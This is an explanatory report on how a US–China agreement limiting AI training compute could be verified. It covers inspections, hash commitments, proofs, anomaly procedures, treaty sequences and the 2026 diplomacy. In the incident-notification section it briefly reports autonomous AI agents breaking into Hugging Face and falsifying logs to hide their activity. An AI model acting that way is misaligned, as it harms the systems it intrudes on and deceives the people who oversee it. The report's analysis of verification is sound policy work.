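Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical verification methods that are not yet ready. In 2024 they judged that most of the technical methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that inspectors could start immediately. For example, future chips might report their own location securely, but until then inspectors can count the chips in person.

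Access can also replace some monitoring of what the chips do. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering questions in text requires much less outside traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the connections but would not need to see the operator's code.

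The most drastic substitute is to switch the chips off. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, inspectors start with ongoing physical access. If they still cannot tell what some of the hardware is doing, the operator turns it off and the inspectors verify that it stays off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, similarly allows a country to keep using AI chips as long as supervision can verify that the use is safe. It cites the example of American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless a government inspector is present.

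This argument is convincing for locating chips but weaker for identifying what they are computing. Inspectors standing beside a rack cannot see what it is calculating, however many of them there are. The remaining options are to restrict the hardware or shut it down, and both impose costs on an operator that is doing nothing wrong. More access also reveals more secrets. Physical access therefore works best as a temporary arrangement. The host loses money while its chips are idle, so it has a reason to accept monitors that would let it turn them back on.

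### Checking the declared work

A hash proves that a record has not changed since the operator hashed it, but not that the recorded work was permitted. To check that, somebody has to examine the original data, which may include a company's most valuable models and its customers' messages.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, contains the best-known solution. It proposes narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data centre and a **mutually verified data centre** that the parties would build, maintain and guard jointly. The hardware would produce hashes or similar commitments. The operator would later send the original data in encrypted form to the joint data centre, where computers would check whether it matched the commitments and whether the work followed the rules. Neither government could read the data, and only the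 result would leave the joint centre. The verifier could also supply secret tests that the operator could not prepare for.

Both sides would first inspect all the hardware, which would then remain under continuous monitoring. So in this scheme too, the privacy of the later checks depends on close physical inspection at the start.

The commitments can be produced by the AI chips themselves or by a device on the network, like the gateway described above. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features, which keep data private during a calculation and certify which program ran. Harack and colleagues suggest using both methods, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole system. They expect new chip features to take several years to spread, while external devices might be ready after several months of focused work. They rated rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable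 in 2025 but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

Cankaya prefers to keep the data in the host's own building. Three small, isolated groups of computers would each re-run the sampled work. The host would trust one group, the verifier another and a third party the last. No answer would leave until the results matched. This avoids sending secrets abroad, but every monitored data centre would need its own set of computers, and each set would be another place where secrets could leak. A joint data centre would be easier to guard closely, but it would hold several countries' secrets at once. Cankaya leaves the choice to be settled in a treaty.

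Either way, the computers have to reproduce the original results exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so two machines that add in different orders can get slightly different answers from the same model. Cankaya reports reproducing one small model's calculations exactly by recording how the original machine ordered its additions. Doing this quickly for much larger models is still an engineering problem.

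A **zero-knowledge proof**, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data, could eventually remove the need for jointly trusted computers. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single A100 chip needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At that speed, 300 proofs would take almost three days and 3,000 would take four weeks. Several dozen chips could produce 3,000 proofs in a day, so proving a sample of passes is feasible for models of that size, though the largest models would take much longer.

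### When a check fails

A failed check may result from cheating, a faulty component or a mistake in the software. Cankaya distinguishes three cases:

| What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The operator cannot produce data that matches the hash | The operator has failed the check |
| Re-running the work gives a different result | Investigation, since the declaration may be false or the equipment faulty |
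| The checking computers disagree with each other | They release no result, and the disagreement itself leads to an investigation |

The parties would have to agree in advance on a procedure for gradually disclosing more information about an anomaly until they can tell whether error or malice caused it. They would also need to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. The checks lose their deterrent effect if an operator can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation.

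Cankaya does not specify the steps of the investigation, calling this partly a political question. A reasonable procedure might be to repeat the calculation on different machines, then examine neighbouring records, and finally send inspectors to look at the hardware. Each step would reveal more than the last, so the host would want to know what justifies moving to the next one. Negotiators of the nuclear test ban treaty argued over a similar question in the mid-1990s.

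A malicious device could fail on purpose to send its owner a yes-or-no signal about the secret data. Cankaya therefore proposes that the parties agree on a number of permitted faults, above which they would become suspicious.

### What exists in December 2026

The parts of such a system are at very different stages:

| Part | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|
| Visits and serial-number checks | In use for export controls |
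| Cameras and seals | In use for nuclear safeguards |
| Ordinary network taps | In commercial use, for example at the Frankfurt stock exchange |
| Network gateway that neither state has to trust | Published design |
| Power sensor for a chip | Tests on single chips |
| Power meter for a whole site | Simulation |
| Exact re-running of AI work | Proof of concept on a small model |
| Jointly trusted computers for AI checks | Proposals, with simpler precedents for nuclear warheads |
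| Procedure for resolving anomalies | Unwritten |

The warhead precedents are encouraging. One system, CIVET, uses a closed device to analyse a warhead's radiation and shows inspectors only whether the object passes. But CIVET performs one narrow task, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to examine a very wide variety of programs.

The power experiments are also far from treaty conditions. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters on one chip, and did not test an operator that adapted to the monitor. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. In late 2026, an agreement could start with visits, chip counts and cameras, but could not yet rely on continuous monitoring of workloads.

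### Daley's objection

Better technology may not be enough to make monitoring acceptable. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that familiar verification problems reinforce one another in AI, so that solving one can make another worse. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a compute threshold.

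He first applies the transparency–security trade-off to data centres. The same cluster may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers. To check whether a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might need to know how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. This information would also show how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power for a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support military work.

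Even very limited reports can reveal more when combined. Confirming that each training run complied would reveal how often a laboratory starts one. Gaps in the reports caused by breakdowns would show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications to estimate when the next model will be ready.

Daley points out that AI will improve the analysis. The software that detects a forbidden training run can also be used to infer other things from the same data, and a rival can store today's data and analyse it again with better software. A host therefore has to consider what its data might reveal later as well as now.

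Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier research in which observers worked out the design of an AI model from a chip's magnetic emissions. A sensor that verifiers install to detect training could therefore also reveal trade secrets if its raw readings left the building.

The last part of the argument is political. No monitor is perfect, so governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and opponents of an agreement can present any remaining gap as proof that it is unverifiable. Daley describes the result as a loop. The host restricts access because it fears espionage, and this leaves more uncertainty. Critics then demand stricter monitoring, which makes the host more afraid, so a better monitor could make an agreement harder to reach.

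He concludes that monitoring has to be filterable, meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else. The host must also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, because a promise by inspectors to ignore what they were not supposed to see would not be enough. He wants designers to measure what each device reveals, including after repeated queries and in combination with other data, and to limit how long anyone can keep the results.

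### What the designers can answer

The designers anticipated much of the risk that inspections would expose sensitive information. The network gateway releases only hashes, and the operator receives a copy of everything that leaves. In Cankaya's system, the sensors that detect unauthorised radio or sound signals would send the verifier only an alarm. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors have less to see. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large uses of compute.

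An AI system could also read the secret data and answer only simple questions about it. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an auditor of this kind that gives true-or-false answers and limits how many questions the verifier can ask. A hostile verifier could therefore extract only about 80 bits per session, as much information as about 80 yes-or-no answers.

Eighty bits are far too few to steal a model, which takes up many billions of bits, but they are enough to reveal a research schedule. Recording whether a laboratory had a large training run under way in each week of the year takes only 52 bits. A limit that protects code and models almost perfectly may therefore do little to protect the strategic information that worries Daley. Restricting what the verifier can ask would help more. For example, the verifier could be allowed to ask whether a run broke the rules but not when it took place.

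Hashes have a similar weakness. They hide what the data contains, but their number may still show how busy the site is unless the gateway sends them at a constant rate. Cankaya's proposal also lets the operator publicly label each hash with the kind of activity it belongs to. The labels would make random checks more useful, but compliance data of this kind could expose a laboratory's routine, so a cautious operator could leave them out.

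Delaying reports is another possible protection. A verifier that received one report every three months would learn little about the dates of individual runs. But 10,000 chips can reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days, so a forbidden run could be over before the report arrived. Daley insists that an agreement should provide a warning before a model is finished. The parties could delay routine reports and send alarms immediately, provided false alarms were rare enough not to reveal the schedule of runs.

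His objection is strongest for schedules and military uses. It is weaker for total capacity, because outsiders can already estimate the size of sites such as Colossus and Horinger from satellite images, and monitors would only make those estimates more precise.

The loop is also not inevitable, because better detection requires more disclosure with some methods, such as raw power readings, but not with others. A verifier that checks 3,000 hashes instead of 300 can detect much smaller violations, and the host reveals hardly anything more if the computers release only a pass or a fail. Daley supports the loop with examples from nuclear arms control, since it has not yet been tested in an AI agreement.

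The designers have good arguments that a single device can limit what it sends out if guards keep the hardware secure, but they have not shown that a whole system of monitors can protect a state's secrets from a rival that also has satellites, spies and years of stored data. Daley calls filterability against such an adversary a conjecture, and accepts that no device can control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

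Before any treaty exists, joint experiments could help establish how much monitors reveal beyond compliance. Daley recommends short rounds of testing, modelled on the work of the scientific group that spent two decades preparing the nuclear test ban's monitoring system, but much faster. For example, two countries could install monitors in a data centre that holds no secrets and run it for several months. A team given only the compliance reports and public information would then try to reconstruct what the operator had been doing. The power experiments of 2026 measured how well monitors detect training, not how much else they reveal. Daley cites one project that did measure leakage, but it covered only six narrow verification tasks.

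## Proposed sequences for a US–China AI agreement

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it, so the only sequences for verifying a limit are experts' proposals. These differ on where to begin. One starts with remote data, and inspectors visit if something looks wrong. Another starts with locating the chips. The most recent, by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, describes three approaches that the two governments could combine, in no fixed order.

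### A monitoring network and automatic inspections

After their study of past treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues designed an AI treaty organisation. It would begin with a "Global AI Monitoring Network", which would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and readings that operators volunteer. Inspections would come second, and either an anomaly in the data or a request from a member state could trigger one. The most important facilities would also receive routine visits.

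The automatic trigger is the most original part of the proposal. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector, so verification shouldn't depend on one government's willingness to accuse another. In a US–China agreement, the suspect would be a great power and could refuse to admit inspectors even if the inspection were triggered automatically.

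The design doesn't specify how sensitive the trigger should be. If the network checked 100 sites in each country every week and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would trigger 52 needless inspections a year in each country, almost three times the 18 that New START allowed. To stay within that limit, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.35%.

At first, each government would reveal mostly commercial information, though records of cloud use could identify sensitive customers. Much of this information would come from the monitored state or its companies, so a violator could falsify its grid data and volunteer nothing. The network therefore needs some early on-site visits to check its sources.

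Andersson Sundén and colleagues designed the system for a treaty with many members and consider bilateral exchanges insufficient. If two states adopted it, they would have no neutral secretariat to run the network and would have to agree on someone else to decide what counts as an anomaly.

### Finding the chips first

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council. Its verification has a practical order:

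1. Intelligence agencies and domestic police locate existing AI chips, using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.
2. Governments consolidate the chips in facilities they can monitor, and track new chips from the factory.
3. Monitors establish whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.
4. This makes it possible to enforce the limits on training. Runs above 10^24 operations are forbidden, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring.

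Governments take these steps in order, whether or not they suspect a violation, because they have to find a chip before they can move it to a monitored building, and monitor it before they can rule out a forbidden run. Challenge inspections therefore come at the start, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues keep most inspections in reserve.

It is hard to know when the first step is complete. About 1,000 H100 chips could reach 10^24 operations in a month. If China has the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s, as ChinaTalk estimated, the search would have to account for 99.96% of them to rule out such a run, and no published estimate of the total is close to that precise.

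Each government would reveal far more than under the monitoring network, including a full inventory of its chips and their locations. The draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, with the restrictions enforced partly through interviews with researchers. It concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. In return, the draft supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so neither country would have to rely entirely on a joint inspectorate.

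### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific, verifiable claims. It describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. These methods differ in maturity, and Shih and colleagues want further research and testing before governments choose among them.

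Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a form of oversight in which independent evaluators would have continuing access to AI companies while they train models. In the Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao compares this plan with Chinese practice. Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but the binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, so a model that a company kept for its own use might escape them. Neither arrangement gives a foreign government any evidence, so each country would have to trust the other's regulator or evaluators.

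Proof would rely on cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre, Dong argues that these methods already work. However, they are still too slow for routine use on the largest models. Infrastructure would include power and network monitors in data centres.

If the governments introduced these approaches as they became ready, national oversight could come first, then chip records and simple monitors, and finally proofs. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board recommends a similar progression for hardware, from tracking compute to building checks into the equipment.

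This approach would probably reveal the least at each step, because each check would address only one question. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the same principle. The parties would agree on a narrow set of claims and withhold everything else, including models, customer data and unrelated details of their infrastructure. Intelligence, whistleblowers and audits would provide additional evidence.

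| | Monitoring network | MIRI draft | Three approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Grid, trade and cloud data | Locating chips | No fixed start; national oversight is the most ready |
| Next step begins when | The data show an anomaly, a state asks or a routine visit is due | Governments have found and gathered the chips | Another method is ready |
| Governments reveal | Commercial data, then the inside of some sites | All significant chips and some research | Evidence for one claim at a time |

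### Twenty-nine days

A violation of a training limit can be over quickly. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an H100. Real training runs achieve only part of the peak, so assume 40%. The time to reach 10^26 operations is

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Other combinations give very different times:

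| Chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues set no deadlines for their inspections, so this comparison uses those in the nuclear test ban treaty. The treaty allows four days for a vote, six days from the request to the inspectors' arrival, and up to three more days before they start work. Suppose that power data arrive once a week, a forbidden run begins just after a report, analysts need three days to rule out ordinary causes, and inspectors take two days to travel if no vote is required.

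| Step | With a vote | With an automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Power data show an anomaly | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| Analysts finish and the request goes out | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Council approves | Day 14 | No vote |
| Inspectors arrive | Day 16 | Day 12 |
| Inspectors start work | Day 19 | Day 15 |

With 100,000 chips, inspectors would begin 10 days before the run ends under the voting rule and 14 days before under the automatic rule. If the power data arrived every 30 days, the run would finish before analysts saw the anomaly. In this example, more frequent reports save up to 23 days, while removing the vote saves only four. Removing the vote could save more time between two states, because the alternative to an automatic trigger is a negotiation that the accused state can prolong.

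Doubling the number of chips to 200,000 shortens the run to about 14 days, so under either rule inspectors would arrive too late to interrupt it.

The same timetable would also affect the two countries differently. If every chip worked on one run at 40% of its peak speed, Huawei's Horinger site would take about 36 days to reach 10^26 operations, while Colossus 2, the American site, would take less than three. A run that large might well achieve a lower share of peak speed. Inspectors following identical rules could interrupt a violation at Horinger but not at Colossus 2, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably call the rules biased.

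Inspectors who arrive late can still establish what happened if the data centre has kept reliable records. This may deter a violation, but it can't undo one, because the operator could already have copied the finished model to another building. To stop a forbidden training run in progress, the parties would need monitors in place before it starts, so the order in MIRI's draft fits a training limit better.

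Waiting for a remote signal before sending inspectors works better if the agreement limits data centre construction. At the Ajman data centre, satellite images showed construction yards 15 months before the steelwork was nearly complete. That would leave ample time to vote on an inspection and fly inspectors to the site.

### Thresholds and algorithmic progress

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. He also wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute were usually too high.

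A compute threshold of 10^26 would therefore have missed most of the 2026 models from one of the world's leading developers. A threshold of 10^25 would cover more of them, but 10,000 chips at a 15-megawatt site could complete a training run of that size in 29 days, and satellite images can't reliably identify a site that small.

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Some openly available models used more than this, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. But 100,000 chips could still cross the threshold in less than a day, faster than any inspection procedure, so the ban depends entirely on monitors that are already running.

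Any fixed threshold also becomes less strict over time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. On 100,000 chips, training time would fall from 29 days to just over three. The parties would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same capability, and each reduction would bring smaller sites into the agreement.

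MIRI's draft lets the parties change the thresholds later, and restricts research into better algorithms so that they need to change them less often. The research restriction would be much harder to verify than the number of chips, since a researcher can work out a new algorithm without a large data centre.

If analysts overestimate the compute behind commercial models that anyone can use, as Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests, they could also wrongly accuse a state of exceeding the limit. To settle such a case, an agreement would need to provide for checking the operator's records inside the data centre.

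### Whether the United States could verify Chinese compliance

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, believes that Chinese compliance with an AI agreement cannot be verified. If he is right, China could ignore a limit that restrains the United States.

This judgement was fair for a limit on training runs in late 2026, when the monitors that might find hidden training were still experimental, but it does not hold for every possible agreement. Epoch AI could establish from public evidence that Horinger was much smaller than Colossus 2, and a government could probably verify a high cap on the size of sites in a similar way. China would have the same problem checking American compliance, and there would be more American computing power to check.

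According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump has also objected to a slowdown on the grounds that China wants to stop American progress because the United States is at least a year ahead. He added that he was "not looking to open it up". Even a perfectly verifiable limit would not resolve this objection, and verification would strengthen it by requiring some openness.

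### Chinese objections

Chinese officials have expressed the opposite suspicion. In September the foreign ministry rebutted American AI companies' calls for slower development and warned against "spreading panic", according to the Chinese news site Guancha. When asked in November about an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups, Yicai reported. A commentary in China Economic Net welcomed talks with the United States but criticised technology and trade barriers.

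According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Beijing supports AI safety but opposes measures that could stop China from catching up. Asia Times (2026) reports claims in Chinese media that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead.

Each country can therefore see the same slowdown as favoring the other. Which of them is right depends largely on what the agreement limits. A cap on the size of training runs holds back the leader first and lets the follower catch up to the cap. MIRI's draft acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead under the draft's training limits. A freeze on the number of chips preserves whatever advantage the leader has in hardware, which would confirm China's fear that the slowdown favors the United States.

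Chip tracking creates a further problem for China. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, and in November it added restrictions on their use of chips in overseas data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute includes smuggled chips, so an accurate inventory could incriminate the companies that own them and help American officials close the smuggling routes. China would have little reason to provide one unless the United States promised not to use it for export enforcement, and such a promise would be hard to verify.

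None of these official statements takes a position on inspections. Chinese researchers, who do not speak for the government, have been more specific. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security studies centre, argued in September that talks could manage shared risks and build technical confidence even as strategic competition continued. Dong's interest in cryptographic proof and the involvement of Chinese researchers in Shih and colleagues' paper also suggest some willingness to explore verification that reveals little information.

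### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks on AI began before the current proposals. CCTV News's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) traces them to a 2023 summit in San Francisco, which led to one meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two countries' leaders affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The official dialogue then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

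On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days later. The commitments since May vary in how firm they are:

| Date in 2026 | Commitment | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
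| May | Hold talks between the two governments on AI | Chinese foreign ministry |
| September | Establish a regular AI dialogue, with a session in November | Both governments |
| September | Establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents | Both governments |
| 10 November | Exchange methods for testing models before release | Bessent, as an expectation |
| 19 November | Cooperate more on AI | Chinese summary of the Shenzhen summit |
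| After the summit | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, in a television interview |

The May entry comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes the September statements as similar, except that the White House replaced "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Sina News reported that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

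The Straits Times article *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's plan for exchanging test methods, and the newspaper's *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* includes the Chinese summary of the November meeting.

The military understanding is the least certain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it was not in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and a satellite could not show whether an officer had approved a computer's recommendation.

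None of these commitments limits compute or training, so inspectors have nothing to verify. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Starting with incident notification

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. Its main purpose is to prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. In July about 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If agents like these entered a Chinese power network, the American government would need a quick way to tell China that it had not sent them.

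In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

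Bessent has described an official sequence that would begin with the communication line and then move to shared protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for cyber and biological threats from non-state groups. Unlike the experts' proposals, it has no inspection stage.

Notification is an easy starting point because it requires no foreign inspectors and reveals only selected events. But nobody checks these declarations, so a government could stay silent about an embarrassing incident. Hiding an incident carries some risk when it affects the other country. If the victim independently traced 60% of such incidents to their source, a government that hid three of them would have about a 94% chance of being found out at least once. Over several years, each side could learn how honest the other's reports were.

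The channel would not reveal a secret training run that caused no incident, but it could speed up a later verification system. The staff who handle incident reports could also ask about an unexplained rise in a data centre's power use the day it appeared, while preparations for an inspection continued.

Experts disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls. That would keep the talks manageable but exclude one of China's main grievances. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai expected the opposite emphasis, because the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating the AI talks.

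CCTV compared the channel with the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the Soviet and US governments agreed on in June 1963 and opened that August. The hotline was not used for verification, and the partial nuclear test ban of the same summer did not need inspectors.

It is unclear whether the AI channel is already working. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in the autumn that he understood it was, but in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
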